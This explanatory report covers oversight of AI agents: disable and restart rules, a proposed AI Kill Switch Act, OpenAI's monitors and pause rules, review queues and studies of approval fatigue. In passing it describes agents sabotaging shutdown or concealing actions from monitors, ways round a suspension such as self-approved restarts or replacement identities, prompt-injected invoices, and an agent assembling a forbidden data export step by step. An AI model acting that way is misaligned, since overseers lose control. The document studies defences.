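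### Microsoft's rule for disabled agents

Microsoft has built a version of this asymmetry into Entra, its identity service, which can give each AI agent its own account. Microsoft uses "owner" for the technical administrators who manage an agent's settings and credentials, which is narrower than the usual meaning of the person responsible for the agent. Sponsors are business staff who answer for the agent's purpose and decide whether the company still needs it. In the invoice case, the head of finance systems would probably be the sponsor, and the engineer who changed the retry step might be an Entra owner.

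A sponsor can disable an agent but needs an owner or an administrator to enable it again. According to Microsoft, disabling an agent blocks users from reaching it and prevents it from receiving new access tokens. This may not stop work already under way.

In May 2026, Microsoft's documentation was inconsistent about whether sponsors could re-enable a disabled agent. One paragraph said that owners could and sponsors couldn't, while another listed "enabling and disabling agents" among sponsors' permissions. Entra Diff's *Agent Owners Sponsors Managers* (2026), an entry in a log of changes to the documentation, shows that on 4 September Microsoft deleted "enabling" and added that sponsors can't re-enable or restore agents. *Manage Agent Identities End User*, another entry in the log, shows a matching addition to the user guide. These edits clarify the documented rule but don't establish whether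 the software ever let sponsors re-enable agents. A company that relies on the rule should test it by signing in as a sponsor and trying to re-enable a disabled agent.

Microsoft's rule makes it easy to stop an agent. Every agent must have at least one sponsor. A company can appoint a group as sponsor, and any member of the group can disable the agent. Owners are optional, but if an agent has none, only an administrator with certain roles can re-enable it. A company that runs agents at weekends should therefore have one of these administrators on call.

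But the rule doesn't require that different people repair and restart an agent. An Entra owner can change an agent's configuration and then re-enable it alone, so the engineer could approve his own repair. Microsoft also allows software to be an owner so that companies can manage agents automatically, and such an owner could presumably restart an agent with no person involved.

Creating a replacement agent is another way around a suspension. Microsoft lets the owners of a blueprint, the template for a type of agent, create new agent identities from it through an application with the right permission. If a new identity receives the same access to the bank, the payments resume while the suspended agent stays disabled. The invoice company would have to require the finance manager's approval for replacements as well as reinstatements.

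### The lockout rule in US workplaces

Factories faced the question of who may restart a machine long before AI agents existed. Before a US worker reaches into a machine to service it, they cut off its power and fasten a lock to the switch. Under the federal rule 29 CFR 1910.147(e)(3), the worker who applied the lock must be the one to remove it. According to *Release from Lockout/Tagout*, a tutorial from the US workplace-safety regulator OSHA, workers must check before the machine starts that no tools or spare parts remain, that the machine is intact and that everyone is clear. They must also tell the affected employees that the locks are off.

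This looks like the opposite of Microsoft's rule, under which the sponsor who stopped an agent can't restart it. The rules differ because of what each person knows. A worker who was reaching into a press knows best whether their hands are clear, while a sponsor who disables the invoice agent after seeing a duplicate payment may not know why it happened. Under both rules, someone who only wants the work to resume can't restart the machine or agent alone.

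The personal lock is worth copying. When several people work on one machine, each applies a lock, and the machine can't start until they have all removed their own. Suppose the security team suspends the invoice agent because it suspects a stolen password, and the finance team suspends it over the duplicate payment. If the software had only one on/off setting, the finance manager's approval to restart the agent would also lift the security team's suspension. Separate holds would keep the agent stopped until each team had released its own.

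If the worker is absent when the machine has to restart, OSHA lets the employer have the lock removed, but only under a documented procedure with training. The employer must verify that the worker is not at the facility, make all reasonable efforts to contact them, and ensure that they know about the removal before they resume work. An OSHA interpretation reprinted by J. J. Keller allows a master key instead of bolt cutters if the employer directs its use and follows the same requirements.

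A company could adopt these steps for a security analyst who suspended an agent and then went home, but they would not be enough. In a factory, the main danger is that the worker is still inside the machine, and verifying that they have left the building rules this out. The analyst's absence does not show whether the agent is safe to restart, so another analyst has to read the case and judge whether the reason for the suspension still applies.

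### The proposed AI Kill Switch Act

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would let the federal government order a company to stop an AI system. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, introduced the bill as H.R. 9917 on 23 July 2026. In October, PolicyRisk's tracking page, also titled *AI Kill Switch Act*, listed the bill as in committee, with twelve cosponsors, two of them Republicans, and no roll-call votes.

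The text that Lieu published, dated 13 July, applies to systems whose development used computing power worth more than $100 million. The company must also offer the system to others and, with its affiliates, have earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. The Secretary of Homeland Security would issue the order, acting through the director of the federal cybersecurity agency, CISA, and after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. The Secretary would first have to determine that a "covered incident" had occurred outside testing. Such incidents include:

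- unintended conduct by the system that kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage;
- sabotage of a lawful instruction to shut the system down;
- concealment by the system of its capabilities, intentions or actions from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
- a loss of control, in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator didn't intend.

The Secretary could then order the company to stop running the model, cut off some or all of its users, or shut it down. The company would have to preserve the model and its operating data, notify users where practicable, and confirm that it had complied. The government would verify this. Violations could cost up to $20 million a day.

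The bill has no clause on who lifts an order. The company would have 48 hours to petition the Secretary to reconsider, but the order would stay in force meanwhile, and the petition would fail if the Secretary didn't answer within five days. The company would also have 60 days to ask the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., to review the order. Both routes challenge the original order. A company that accepted the order and repaired its system in three weeks would have missed the deadline for a petition, and a court would be poorly suited to assessing the repair. The Secretary could presumably withdraw the order, but the bill sets no test for doing so and no deadline for answering a request.

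The bill only partly addresses the danger of interrupting a system. When writing the rules on what shutdown capability companies must maintain, the Secretary must consider the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure. The Secretary must also consider requiring graduated measures, such as slowing a system down, disabling one capability, or moving dependent services to a backup or an earlier version. The clause on emergency orders doesn't repeat these considerations. It requires action "proportionate to the nature and immediacy" of the incident but doesn't mention the harm that stopping the system might cause.

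A supporter of the bill, quoted in a press release from Rep. Ted Lieu's office, argues that no law now guarantees that the companies building the most powerful models can shut them down. That is a good reason to require the ability to stop a model, but it doesn't address restarting, including for businesses that only use the model. The invoice company is far too small for the bill to cover, but if the government ordered the model behind its agent offline, the agent would stop too, and nobody in the company's permission table could restart it on that model.

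## Which cases go to a reviewer, and what does the dashboard show?

The people in the invoice company's permission table can decide only the cases that reach them. A case enters the review queue when a fixed rule requires approval, the action falls into a high-risk tier, a monitor raises an alert, or the agent asks for help.

### How cases reach the queue

A fixed rule is the simplest way to choose cases for review. The company sends every payment above €25,000 to a person, and anyone can work out in advance which payments that covers. But when the agent paid the packaging supplier €18,400 twice, both payments were below the threshold, so the rule created no case.

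Risk tiers depend on more than the amount. *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows*, a guide from Amazon's cloud-computing business, AWS, sorts actions into three tiers by impact and reversibility. An agent takes "autonomous" actions without involving anyone. It takes "notify" actions without waiting for approval, but an operator learns about them. "Approve" actions wait for a person. For the invoice agent, the three tiers might cover reading an invoice, paying a regular supplier €300, and paying a supplier at a new bank account, respectively.

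A companion guide, AWS's *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions*, is stricter about money. It lists financial transactions, data deletion and communication with outsiders as operations that need more than routine approval. Under this rule, a person would have to approve all 60 of the invoice agent's daily payments, so many companies would probably relax it for small payments.

The guide also recommends considering circumstances such as the time of day and how often the agent has made similar requests. Fixed rules in ordinary code should assign the tier, because a language model that reads the same documents as the agent can be fooled by the same tricks, such as hidden text in an invoice that describes the payment as routine. AWS accepts a model's assessment as an extra input if fixed rules re-check it. A cautious company could let the model raise an action's tier but never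 lower it.

A monitor can catch problems that nobody wrote a rule for, but it may have to examine far more activity than people could read. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* describes how OpenAI filters the activity of its own agents. For most work, lightweight classifiers first look for suspicious patterns in the model's internal activity. An AI reviewer then reads the agent's recent reasoning and tool use. If the reviewer also finds a problem, an investigating agent reconstructs what happened. For sensitive work, another automated check compares the agent's record with network logs before deciding whether to alert a person.

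OpenAI also sends a random 5% of the activity that passes the first check to the next one, in case the classifiers missed something. The invoice company could likewise have a person check a random 5% of the agent's 300 weekly payments, or about 15. Without such a sample, the company would learn about the monitor's false alarms but rarely about its misses.

Finally, an agent can ask a reviewer to decide, for instance when an invoice matches two different orders. These requests can't replace the other methods, because an agent won't ask about a mistake it hasn't recognised, such as the invoice agent's duplicate payment.

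### What current products ask users to approve

In *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, Wang, Li and Tian (2026) used public documentation to survey 21 agent products as of April 2026. They found that 15 pause the agent while it works to ask for approval.

Most of these products ask the user to approve one command or call at a time. Manus, a general-purpose agent, asks for approval of each terminal command, and ChatGPT Actions asks for approval of each call to an outside service. Devin, a coding agent, instead asks the user to approve its plan before it starts and its code changes when it finishes. OpenAI's coding agent Codex works without approval inside a sandbox, an isolated environment, and asks for permission to act outside it. Wang and colleagues cite an Anthropic report that a similar arrangement cut permission prompts in Claude Code by 84%.

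The products also differ in the answers they accept.

| Answers | Example | What the user can do |
|---|---|---|
| Allow or deny | ChatGPT Actions | Decide on this action only |
| Allow, deny or always allow | Claude Code | Also let later actions of the same kind go ahead without a prompt |
| Approve, edit or reject | LangChain, a toolkit for building agents | Correct the details before the agent acts |
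| Approve with comments | Devin's plan reviews | Attach instructions or changes |
| Allow, warn, require a stronger check or deny | Cursor's administrator settings | Set different conditions for different actions |

The most common arrangement is an option to remember the answer, which Wang and colleagues consider the least secure in the long run. Each "always allow" adds to what the agent may do without asking, and they found only two products with any way to narrow those permissions later. AWS recommends limiting such a grant to a specific command, set of parameters or resource, making it revocable, and excluding high-risk actions or asking for confirmation again at intervals. Choosing "always allow" for all payments would end human approval of them, so the finance manager might instead choose it only for payments of up to €2,000 to one supplier at one bank account until the end of the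 year.

Editing a proposed action saves time when the agent has nearly everything right. However, a reviewer might change €1,240 to €12,400 by mistake, and nobody has reviewed the new action, so the software should check the edited version against the same rules as the original.

None of the answer types in the survey lets the user pass a request to someone better placed to judge it, presumably because in many of these products the user is the only person available. A company with several reviewers needs that option, because otherwise a reviewer who doesn't know the answer can only guess or leave the request unanswered.

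Wang and colleagues also compared what users see when they decide. Some products show little more than a request to allow the action, while others show the raw command, which a programmer can judge but an accountant usually can't. The most informative displays, such as a line-by-line comparison of old and new code, appear with less common kinds of approval, while the everyday prompt about a single command tends to show the least.

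### A useful case page

Suppose the invoice agent has been reinstated and proposes to pay a machine-parts supplier whose bank details changed the week before. The payment is above €25,000, so it needs approval. A useful case page, with invented details, might look like this.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Proposed action | Pay €31,200 for invoice 7741 to the bank account ending 3386 |
| Reason for review | Amount above €25,000; new bank account |
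| People and systems affected | The parts supplier; the company's main bank account |
| History | 14 earlier payments to this supplier, all to the account ending 9052 |
| Evidence | Links to the invoice, the order, the delivery note and the email announcing the new account |
| Uncertainty | Nobody has phoned the supplier to confirm the new account |
| Reversibility | The company may not be able to recover the money after the bank sends it |
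| Deadline | Friday 16:00; without an approval by then, the agent doesn't pay |
| Owner | The head of finance systems, with a phone number |

The reviewer needs to see the exact action because a summary can omit the detail that matters most. "Pay parts supplier, €31,200" would match the invoice and the order, so the finance manager could reasonably approve it. The page above shows her that the money would go to an account the company has never paid, because of an email that a fraudster could have sent.

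AWS recommends that the page include the agent's reasoning, an assessment of the impact and a history of what the agent has done. The reasoning can help the reviewer find a misunderstanding, but it is weak evidence that the action is right. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) notes that research has found a model's written reasoning doesn't always reflect its actual goals. The page therefore also needs evidence from outside the agent, such as the bank statement in the duplicate-payment case.

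*An Organization-Scoped LLM Agent Runtime Architecture for Regulated Cybersecurity Operations* (Fatouros, Makridis and colleagues, 2026) proposes a similar case record for security teams at financial firms. Its worked example is an email that probably impersonates a client and requests a transfer of €184,000. The record links to the email, the security alert and a profile of the client's usual language. It includes recommendations to hold the payment and draft a notice to the regulator, both marked as reversible. Linking to the evidence instead of copying it keeps sensitive material in one place and lets the reviewer open the original.

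The record also gives the agent's finding a confidence score of 0.71. A reviewer can use that score only if roughly 71% of findings with the same score turn out to be correct. Fatouros and colleagues haven't yet tested their design in operation. The statement "Nobody has phoned the supplier" is more useful to the finance manager than the score, because she can act on it.

A page can also contain too much information. If the finance manager has to scroll through 40 pages of logs to find the changed account number, she may miss it. The fields in the table fit on one screen, and the page can link to the full logs.

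### Updates, claims and handovers

A case can change while someone is reading it. Suppose the finance manager opens the page at 13:05, and at 13:11 a colleague adds a note that the supplier never changed its bank. The dashboard should display the note immediately and mark it as new. If she presses "Approve" before she notices it, the software should compare the version she read with the current one, refuse the approval and show her what changed.

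Claiming a case reserves it for one reviewer and shows everyone else who has it. Without claims, two reviewers may work on the same case, or each may leave it for the other. Opening a case shouldn't claim it automatically, since people often open one just to look. A claim should lapse after a period without activity, perhaps 15 minutes for urgent cases, so that a case isn't held up while its reviewer is at lunch. A claim shouldn't stop anyone else from suspending the agent.

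When a reviewer's shift ends, the next reviewer needs to know what has been checked, what was found and whose reply is pending. A note such as "Called supplier, left message with accounts department at 16:20" saves the next reviewer a call. The first reviewer should keep the case until the next one accepts it. If the dashboard reassigns cases to someone who has already gone home, they will seem to have a reviewer but nobody will be working on them.

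Escalation means sending a case to someone with more authority or expertise. For example, a payments specialist might send the parts supplier's case to the fraud team. The deadline should stay at 16:00 on Friday, because the bank's cut-off hasn't moved. If a dashboard resets the deadline with each escalation, it can show a case as on time after it has passed through three people and missed the payment run.

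### When nobody answers

Both AWS guides warn against approval requests without a time limit, because an agent may wait indefinitely for a reviewer who is on holiday. If the reviewer doesn't respond in time, the software can alert a second reviewer, then a manager, and finally apply a safe fallback, which AWS says is typically to block the action. For the parts supplier, the dashboard might alert the treasurer at noon on Friday and the finance director at 14:00, then cancel the request at 16:00 if neither has responded.

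*SARC* (2026), a proposed design for governing agents, bases the time limit for review on how long an action can be undone without rising costs. If no operator can answer within that period, the system must treat the action as denied. If the average wait is longer, the company can add reviewers, send them fewer cases, or block that kind of action.

Denial is a good default only when doing nothing is reasonably safe. It works for the parts supplier's payment, because missing Friday's deadline may mean the company owes a late fee. The ambulance agent can't safely do nothing, so it should fall back to the older routing system or a simple rule such as sending the nearest free ambulance.

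### OpenAI's 30-minute rule

An alert about an agent that is already working presents a harder choice, because the agent may continue to do damage while people investigate. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI adopted a 30-minute rule for this situation, which it describes in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026). A likely violation of a critical security boundary triggers an urgent alert to staff on the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects them to pause the activity unless they can conclusively determine within 30 minutes that the alert is a false positive.

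The word "conclusively" matters for alerts that remain unclear. In an invented example, 10 of 100 alerts are real. Within 30 minutes, staff confirm five of these and correctly dismiss 60 of the 90 false alerts, leaving 35 unresolved. OpenAI's rule pauses the five confirmed cases and the 35 unresolved ones, which stops all ten real problems but also causes 30 needless pauses. If work could continue until someone confirmed a problem, there would be no needless pauses, but five real problems would continue.

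OpenAI separately aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after its monitoring surfaces concerning activity. Even if everyone meets both limits, almost an hour could pass before the activity stops. According to the later account in NDTV Profit, high-priority alerts typically reach staff within 15 minutes, and in a September case a person began reviewing three minutes after the monitoring system flagged a breach. According to CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research*, OpenAI's newer system for stopping research jobs blocks further model output within 35 seconds after someone or something decides to stop the job.

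The August rule relies on people to pause the activity. If nobody answers the page, the activity continues unless software stops it. NDTV Profit reports that some critical alerts can now pause the affected work automatically. A company that copies the rule should add a timer that pauses the work if nobody responds, because staff are most likely to miss alerts in the middle of the night.

For the long-running model it paused and later restored in 2026, OpenAI built a monitor that can pause a session and then ask the user, who can let the work continue if the alarm was false. SecurityBrief New Zealand describes an earlier monitor for OpenAI's internal coding agents that reviewed sessions only after they had ended and sent suspicious ones to people, so its findings could only inform later decisions.

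Letting work continue makes sense when mistakes are small and easy to reverse, as with an agent that sorts incoming invoices into folders. For the invoice agent's payments, an immediate pause is better than a 30-minute investigation while payments continue, because the agent could make several more duplicate payments in that time. Waiting 30 minutes is easier to justify when the work is expensive to interrupt, but the work may cause serious harm before the investigation ends.

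### How long cases wait

A 30-minute limit is of little use if the only reviewer is busy for the next hour. Suppose the company adds agents for purchasing, refunds and travel, and sends all their cases to one person. On average, 10 cases arrive each hour and each review takes five minutes. The reviewer can handle 12 cases an hour, but the average case still waits 25 minutes before the reviewer starts on it.

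The wait comes from randomness. Sometimes three cases arrive within a minute, and sometimes one takes 20 minutes. The reviewer can't use the quiet periods in advance to make up for this. The simplest model, which queueing theorists call M/M/1, assumes that cases arrive independently at random at an average rate λ. It also assumes that review times follow an exponential distribution, in which most reviews are short and a few are very long. If μ is the average number of cases the reviewer can complete in an hour, the mean wait in hours is:

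W = λ / (μ(μ − λ))

With λ = 10 and μ = 12, this gives 10 / (12 × 2) = 0.417 hours, or 25 minutes. A new case has an average of λ / (μ − λ) cases ahead of it. Here that is 10 / 2 = 5 cases, including the one under review, and each takes another five minutes on average. If 11 cases arrive an hour instead of 10, the reviewer's spare capacity halves, the average number of cases ahead rises to 11 / 1 = 11, and the wait rises to 55 minutes.

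For two equally capable reviewers who take cases from a shared queue, the formula is:

W = ρ² / (μ(1 − ρ²)), where ρ = λ / 2μ

Here ρ is the share of time each reviewer is busy, which is 10 / 24, or about 42%. The mean wait falls to 0.0175 hours, or about one minute.

| Cases per hour | Reviewers | Share of time busy | Mean wait | Cases undecided after 30 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1 | 50% | 5 minutes | 5% |
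| 10 | 1 | 83% | 25 minutes | 37% |
| 11 | 1 | 92% | 55 minutes | 61% |
| 10 | 2 | 42% | 1 minute | 0.5% |

The last column includes the review itself. With one reviewer and 10 cases an hour, more than a third of cases would reach a 30-minute limit like OpenAI's without a decision. The queue, rather than the difficulty of the case, would cause many of the resulting pauses.

A shared queue also shortens the wait. If each of the two reviewers had a separate queue receiving five cases an hour, the mean wait would be about 3.6 minutes, because one reviewer could be idle while cases waited for the other.

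Sorting the queue by urgency shortens the wait for urgent cases and lengthens it for the rest. Suppose two of the 10 cases that arrive each hour are urgent, and the single reviewer takes any urgent case next after finishing the current one. Urgent cases then wait an average of five minutes and the others 30, while the average over all cases stays at 25.

### Where the formulas fail

Cases often arrive together because they share a cause. If the bank's connection fails at 10:00, the agent may create 40 cases within a minute. If the reviewer spends five minutes on each, the last one waits more than three hours, even if the reviewer can easily handle the average daily number of cases. Quick decisions also matter most during these bursts.

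Review times may not follow an exponential distribution either. *Queue & AI* (2026), which models human attention as a single-server queue, shows that waiting times depend on both how busy the reviewer is and how much review times vary. At 10 cases an hour, if every review took exactly five minutes, the mean wait would be 12.5 minutes. If 90% of reviews took two minutes and 10% took 32, the average review would still take five minutes, but the mean wait would be 53 minutes. Sending the long investigations to a second person could reduce waiting more than speeding up the short reviews.

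The calculation for two reviewers assumes that either can take any case. *Operating Imperfect AI* (2026) makes the same assumption but notes that its results extend to nested skills, where senior reviewers can do everything that junior ones can. The skills of a payments specialist and a security analyst aren't nested. If only the analyst can assess a stolen password, hiring another payments specialist won't shorten the wait for that case.

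Reviewers may also work faster as the queue grows, so the measured wait can look fine while the quality of decisions falls. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) cites evidence from patent offices, where examiners with less time per application searched less and granted more patents, and those patents were less valid on average. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues that sending more cases to a tired reviewer does not necessarily make an agent safer.

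The formulas give long-run averages. Early cases will usually wait less if the queue starts empty each morning, but the day starts with a backlog if the agents work overnight and the reviewer doesn't. If more than 12 cases an hour keep arriving, the average wait never stabilizes. At 13 an hour, the backlog grows by roughly one case every hour.

It's therefore worth measuring the queue as well as calculating it. AWS suggests monitoring the number of waiting cases, but their age is often more informative, since four cases that arrived a minute ago matter less than one from yesterday. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends setting a maximum load for each reviewer and risk tier. When cases exceed that limit, the company should slow the agents down, pause low-priority ones or add reviewers. If the travel agent creates three of the 11 cases an hour, pausing it cuts the mean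 wait from 55 minutes to 10.

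## How well do people review agents' actions?

A short queue helps only if the reviewer can tell harmful actions from harmless ones. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that Claude Code users accept 93% of permission prompts, and Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports 97%. Most of what a coding agent proposes is harmless, so even a careful reviewer would approve nearly all of it, and these high rates don't show that users approve prompts without reading them.

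### Why a high approval rate proves little

Suppose a reviewer at the invoice company examines 1,000 payments, of which 10 are harmful. He holds 80% of the harmful payments and 5% of the rest. He therefore stops eight harmful payments, lets two through, and holds about 50 harmless ones. The table compares him with a colleague who approves everything and another who holds as many payments as he does, but picks them at random.

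| Reviewer | Harmful payments stopped | Harmless payments held | Approval rate | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Examines each payment | 8 of 10 | About 50 | 94% | 95% |
| Approves everything | 0 of 10 | 0 | 100% | 99% |
| Holds payments at random | Probably 0 or 1 | About 57 | 94% | 93% |

The approval rate doesn't distinguish the first reviewer from the third, and the share of correct decisions makes the second look best. A company should count the two kinds of error separately and weigh them by cost. If a harmful payment costs €8,000 and a needless hold costs €15 in staff time, the first reviewer's mistakes cost about €16,700, compared with €80,000 for approving everything. Even if he spends five minutes on each payment, or 83 hours in total, his work is worth paying for.

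Only about one in seven of the payments he holds is harmful, though, so his colleagues will mostly see him as a source of delay. As with the monitor, the company will rarely learn from its ordinary records about the harmful payments he missed. Researchers avoid this problem by showing people known errors and counting how many they catch.

### Experiments with people supervising agents

In the largest such experiment, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. Partway through each session, the vendor changed the text of one permission prompt to show a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Anthropic's automated reviewer blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

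Anthropic published these results to explain why it was making automated review the default, so it had an interest in the outcome. The testers weren't working on their own projects and had little to lose from a bad approval. The decline during sessions may be partly due to a change in who was still answering prompts, since people who click quickly reach their fiftieth prompt sooner. Anthropic doesn't report how many harmless commands the automated reviewer blocked in this experiment. Still, 13.6% is a very poor result for commands that were meant to be obviously dangerous.

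People do somewhat better when they review finished work, but they are bad at knowing when they have failed. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 programmers completed Python tasks with a coding agent. In some tasks, the agent's code contained a defect that the supplied checks didn't detect, and the instructions warned that those checks covered only basic functions. Participants fixed 28 of the 71 defects. In 34 of the other 43 cases, they rated their confidence in the result at 4 or 5 out of 5.

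Skill in Python helped. Beginners fixed 17% of the hidden defects and advanced programmers fixed 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. If the same holds for payments, the invoice company should choose a reviewer who knows suppliers and bank statements over one who knows AI tools.

In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) tested whether a better display would help people judge an agent's answers. Twelve employees of a large technology company judged answers from a web-browsing agent, half of which were wrong. They saw some answers with the agent's ordinary log of steps and screenshots, and others with a new display that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions and linked each to the evidence.

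The results use Hedges' g, the difference between two averages in standard deviations, corrected for small samples. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.8 a large one. With the new display, participants who correctly identified an error did so faster (g = −0.65), but overall accuracy barely changed (0.18). When they accepted a wrong answer, they were much more confident in it (0.85). One likely reason is that the display followed the agent's own reasoning, so participants saw a green tick even when the agent had wrongly concluded that it had met a requirement.

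All these estimates are imprecise because there were only 12 participants. Participants in an earlier part of the project said they accepted wrong answers because the agent's process looked reasonable, but an agent can follow a sensible plan and still get the answer wrong by misreading one web page.

### What developers say they do

In *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), Wu, Wermke and colleagues surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61% still often approved at least one type of agent action without close review, as did 67% of the other developers, a difference that could easily be due to chance. How carefully someone reviews code is therefore a poor guide to how they handle permission prompts, and code review can miss the damage from a bad approval because a command can delete data without leaving any trace in the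 code.

Among developers who knew of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved something without close review, compared with 43% of the rest. Heavy users might both hear about more incidents and approve more actions, but the difference remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. Developers working on safety-critical systems also reported less scrutiny for six of the seven types of action. These self-reports can't establish cause, and the sample doesn't represent all developers, but the results make it doubtful that a training session about past incidents would be enough to improve review.

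*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* attributes part of the trouble in 105 of 290 user reports to problems with human review. In 80, users had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the approval prompt gave them little to review, for instance because it named a script without showing what it would do to their files.

### Why reviewers miss harmful actions

Long before AI agents existed, psychologists studied automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated system's output despite evidence against it, and complacency, in which people check a usually reliable system less and less. In the 1980s, Lisanne Bainbridge added in "Ironies of Automation" that operators who only supervise lose the practice they need when they have to step in. The participants who trusted a reasonable-looking process show something very like automation bias with agents. The loss of skill is less well established.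 One of the 12 AI users whom Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed felt it happening, but nobody measured it.

Habituation means responding less to something after seeing it many times. Earlier researchers found that people habituate to browser warnings and consent dialogs. People who work with agents usually speak of approval fatigue, which combines habituation with tiredness from making many decisions. A break might relieve the tiredness, but the reviewer would probably still click through a familiar prompt afterwards.

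Anthropic's usage data fit this explanation. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents but only 3% of its permission prompts. Plans are rarer and longer, although they also give users more to disagree with. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. They warn against software that treats repeated approvals as a lasting preference, since the user may be tired of being asked.

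People also tend to miss what they are searching for more often when it is rare, such as a weapon in an X-ray of luggage. They stop looking sooner and want stronger evidence before they raise an alarm. The evidence that this happens when people review agents' actions is indirect. Anthropic's testers saw one dangerous command per session and caught 13.6% of these commands. In the two experiments described next, between a third and a half of the requests were harmful, and people caught roughly 40% to 75% of them. The tasks and participants differed too much to attribute the gap to rarity alone. Still, a company whose agent goes wrong once in 100 actions should expect its reviewers to do worse than people in a study where half the requests are harmful.

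### Asking less often

One remedy for approval fatigue is to ask people fewer questions. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested one way of doing this with 113 people who had no professional software background. They supervised a simulated assistant through 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had requested. One group reviewed each action individually, and another relied on an automated reviewer. The third group set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data.

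The rules cut the average number of prompts from 18.0 to 10.9, but people with rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less of the overreach than people who approved each action (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1). The rules didn't reliably save time once Yan included the time people spent setting them.

Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so they still had to make most of the difficult decisions themselves. Of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead in this group, participants had personally approved 133. It isn't clear why they approved more than people without rules, though having set a rule may have made them feel protected.

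This result is a bigger problem for "ask" rules than for rules in general. If the invoice company forbids its agent from paying any bank account that staff haven't confirmed by phone, a tired reviewer can't approve such a payment by mistake. But the agent will also refuse a legitimate payment to a supplier that has just changed banks.

A company can also ask people to review larger pieces of work. Dhanorkar and Passi (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* and found that they set limits and plan with agents beforehand, as well as monitoring them and reviewing the results. Mitchell and colleagues recommend showing related actions together for review. If the finance manager saw a day's 60 proposed payments in one list, sorted by invoice number, two payments for the same invoice would be next to each other, whereas she could easily miss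 the duplicate in 60 separate prompts. But the payments would have to wait until the list was ready, and she might skim it.

### Showing the combined consequence

Suppose the finance manager tells an agent to send the auditor only summary totals, and the agent later asks to send the auditor `report.csv`. The recipient is correct and the file name looks ordinary, but several steps earlier the agent copied every invoice into the file. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) designed an approval screen for such cases. It quotes the user's original restriction, shows the exact action, and states the combined effect of that action and the earlier steps, with links to the steps that support the statement.

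They compared four screens, each with 20 volunteers who made 12 decisions. Half of the requests were unsafe.

| What the screen showed | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Those details, the user's restriction and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
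| The same facts, organised around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people the relevant facts at all. People approved fewer unsafe actions with the consequence screen than with the full log, but the adjusted difference was 7.9 points, with a 95% credible interval from 19.7 points better to 3.8 points worse, so the screen may be no better than the log at preventing unsafe approvals. Reviews with the screen were somewhat faster than with the log, but they took twice as long as with the short description, and participants' average workload score rose from 27.3 to 43.0.

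At these rates, reviewers who saw a short description of each of the invoice company's 1,000 payments would stop four or five of the 10 harmful ones and wrongly hold about 82 harmless ones. With the consequence screen, they would stop seven or eight and wrongly hold about 140. At the costs assumed earlier, stopping three more harmful payments easily justifies nearly 60 more needless holds. The extra time might not be justified for an AI agent that books €90 train tickets.

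The screen also depends on the software that traces what the agent did. In a separate test, Hossain and colleagues' software flagged 107 of 120 violations, missed seven, and reported that it lacked the evidence to judge the other six. The researchers haven't yet tested whether reviewers notice when the stated consequence is wrong, which is a serious gap given Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' result with the green ticks.

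### Planted test cases and rotation

A company can measure its reviewers during ordinary work by adding invented harmful cases to the queue and counting how many they catch, after making sure that approving one has no effect. The estimate will be rough. If a reviewer catches 16 of 20 test cases, the measured catch rate is 80%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 58% to 92%. The estimate also covers only the kinds of harm the company thought to include, and reviewing test cases takes time away from real ones.

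Test cases might also keep reviewers alert, but the effect may be brief. Dissanayake and colleagues' participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came directly after a task in which the agent had visibly failed, but one of 11 when the agent had done one task correctly in between. The second figure comes from only six people, and the failures weren't presented as tests. Telling reviewers how they did could be more useful. After participants saw their results following the first three tasks, the share of hidden defects they fixed rose from 28% to 51%. There was no comparison group, so some of that rise could be due to practice.

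Rotation means replacing reviewers after a certain time or number of decisions. None of these studies tested it with agents. The case for it comes from older research on monitoring and from the decline in Anthropic's experiment. Rotation requires more trained reviewers and more handovers. Fresh reviewers may still perform poorly, as Anthropic's testers missed about 83% of the dangerous commands even early in a session.

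### Automated first review

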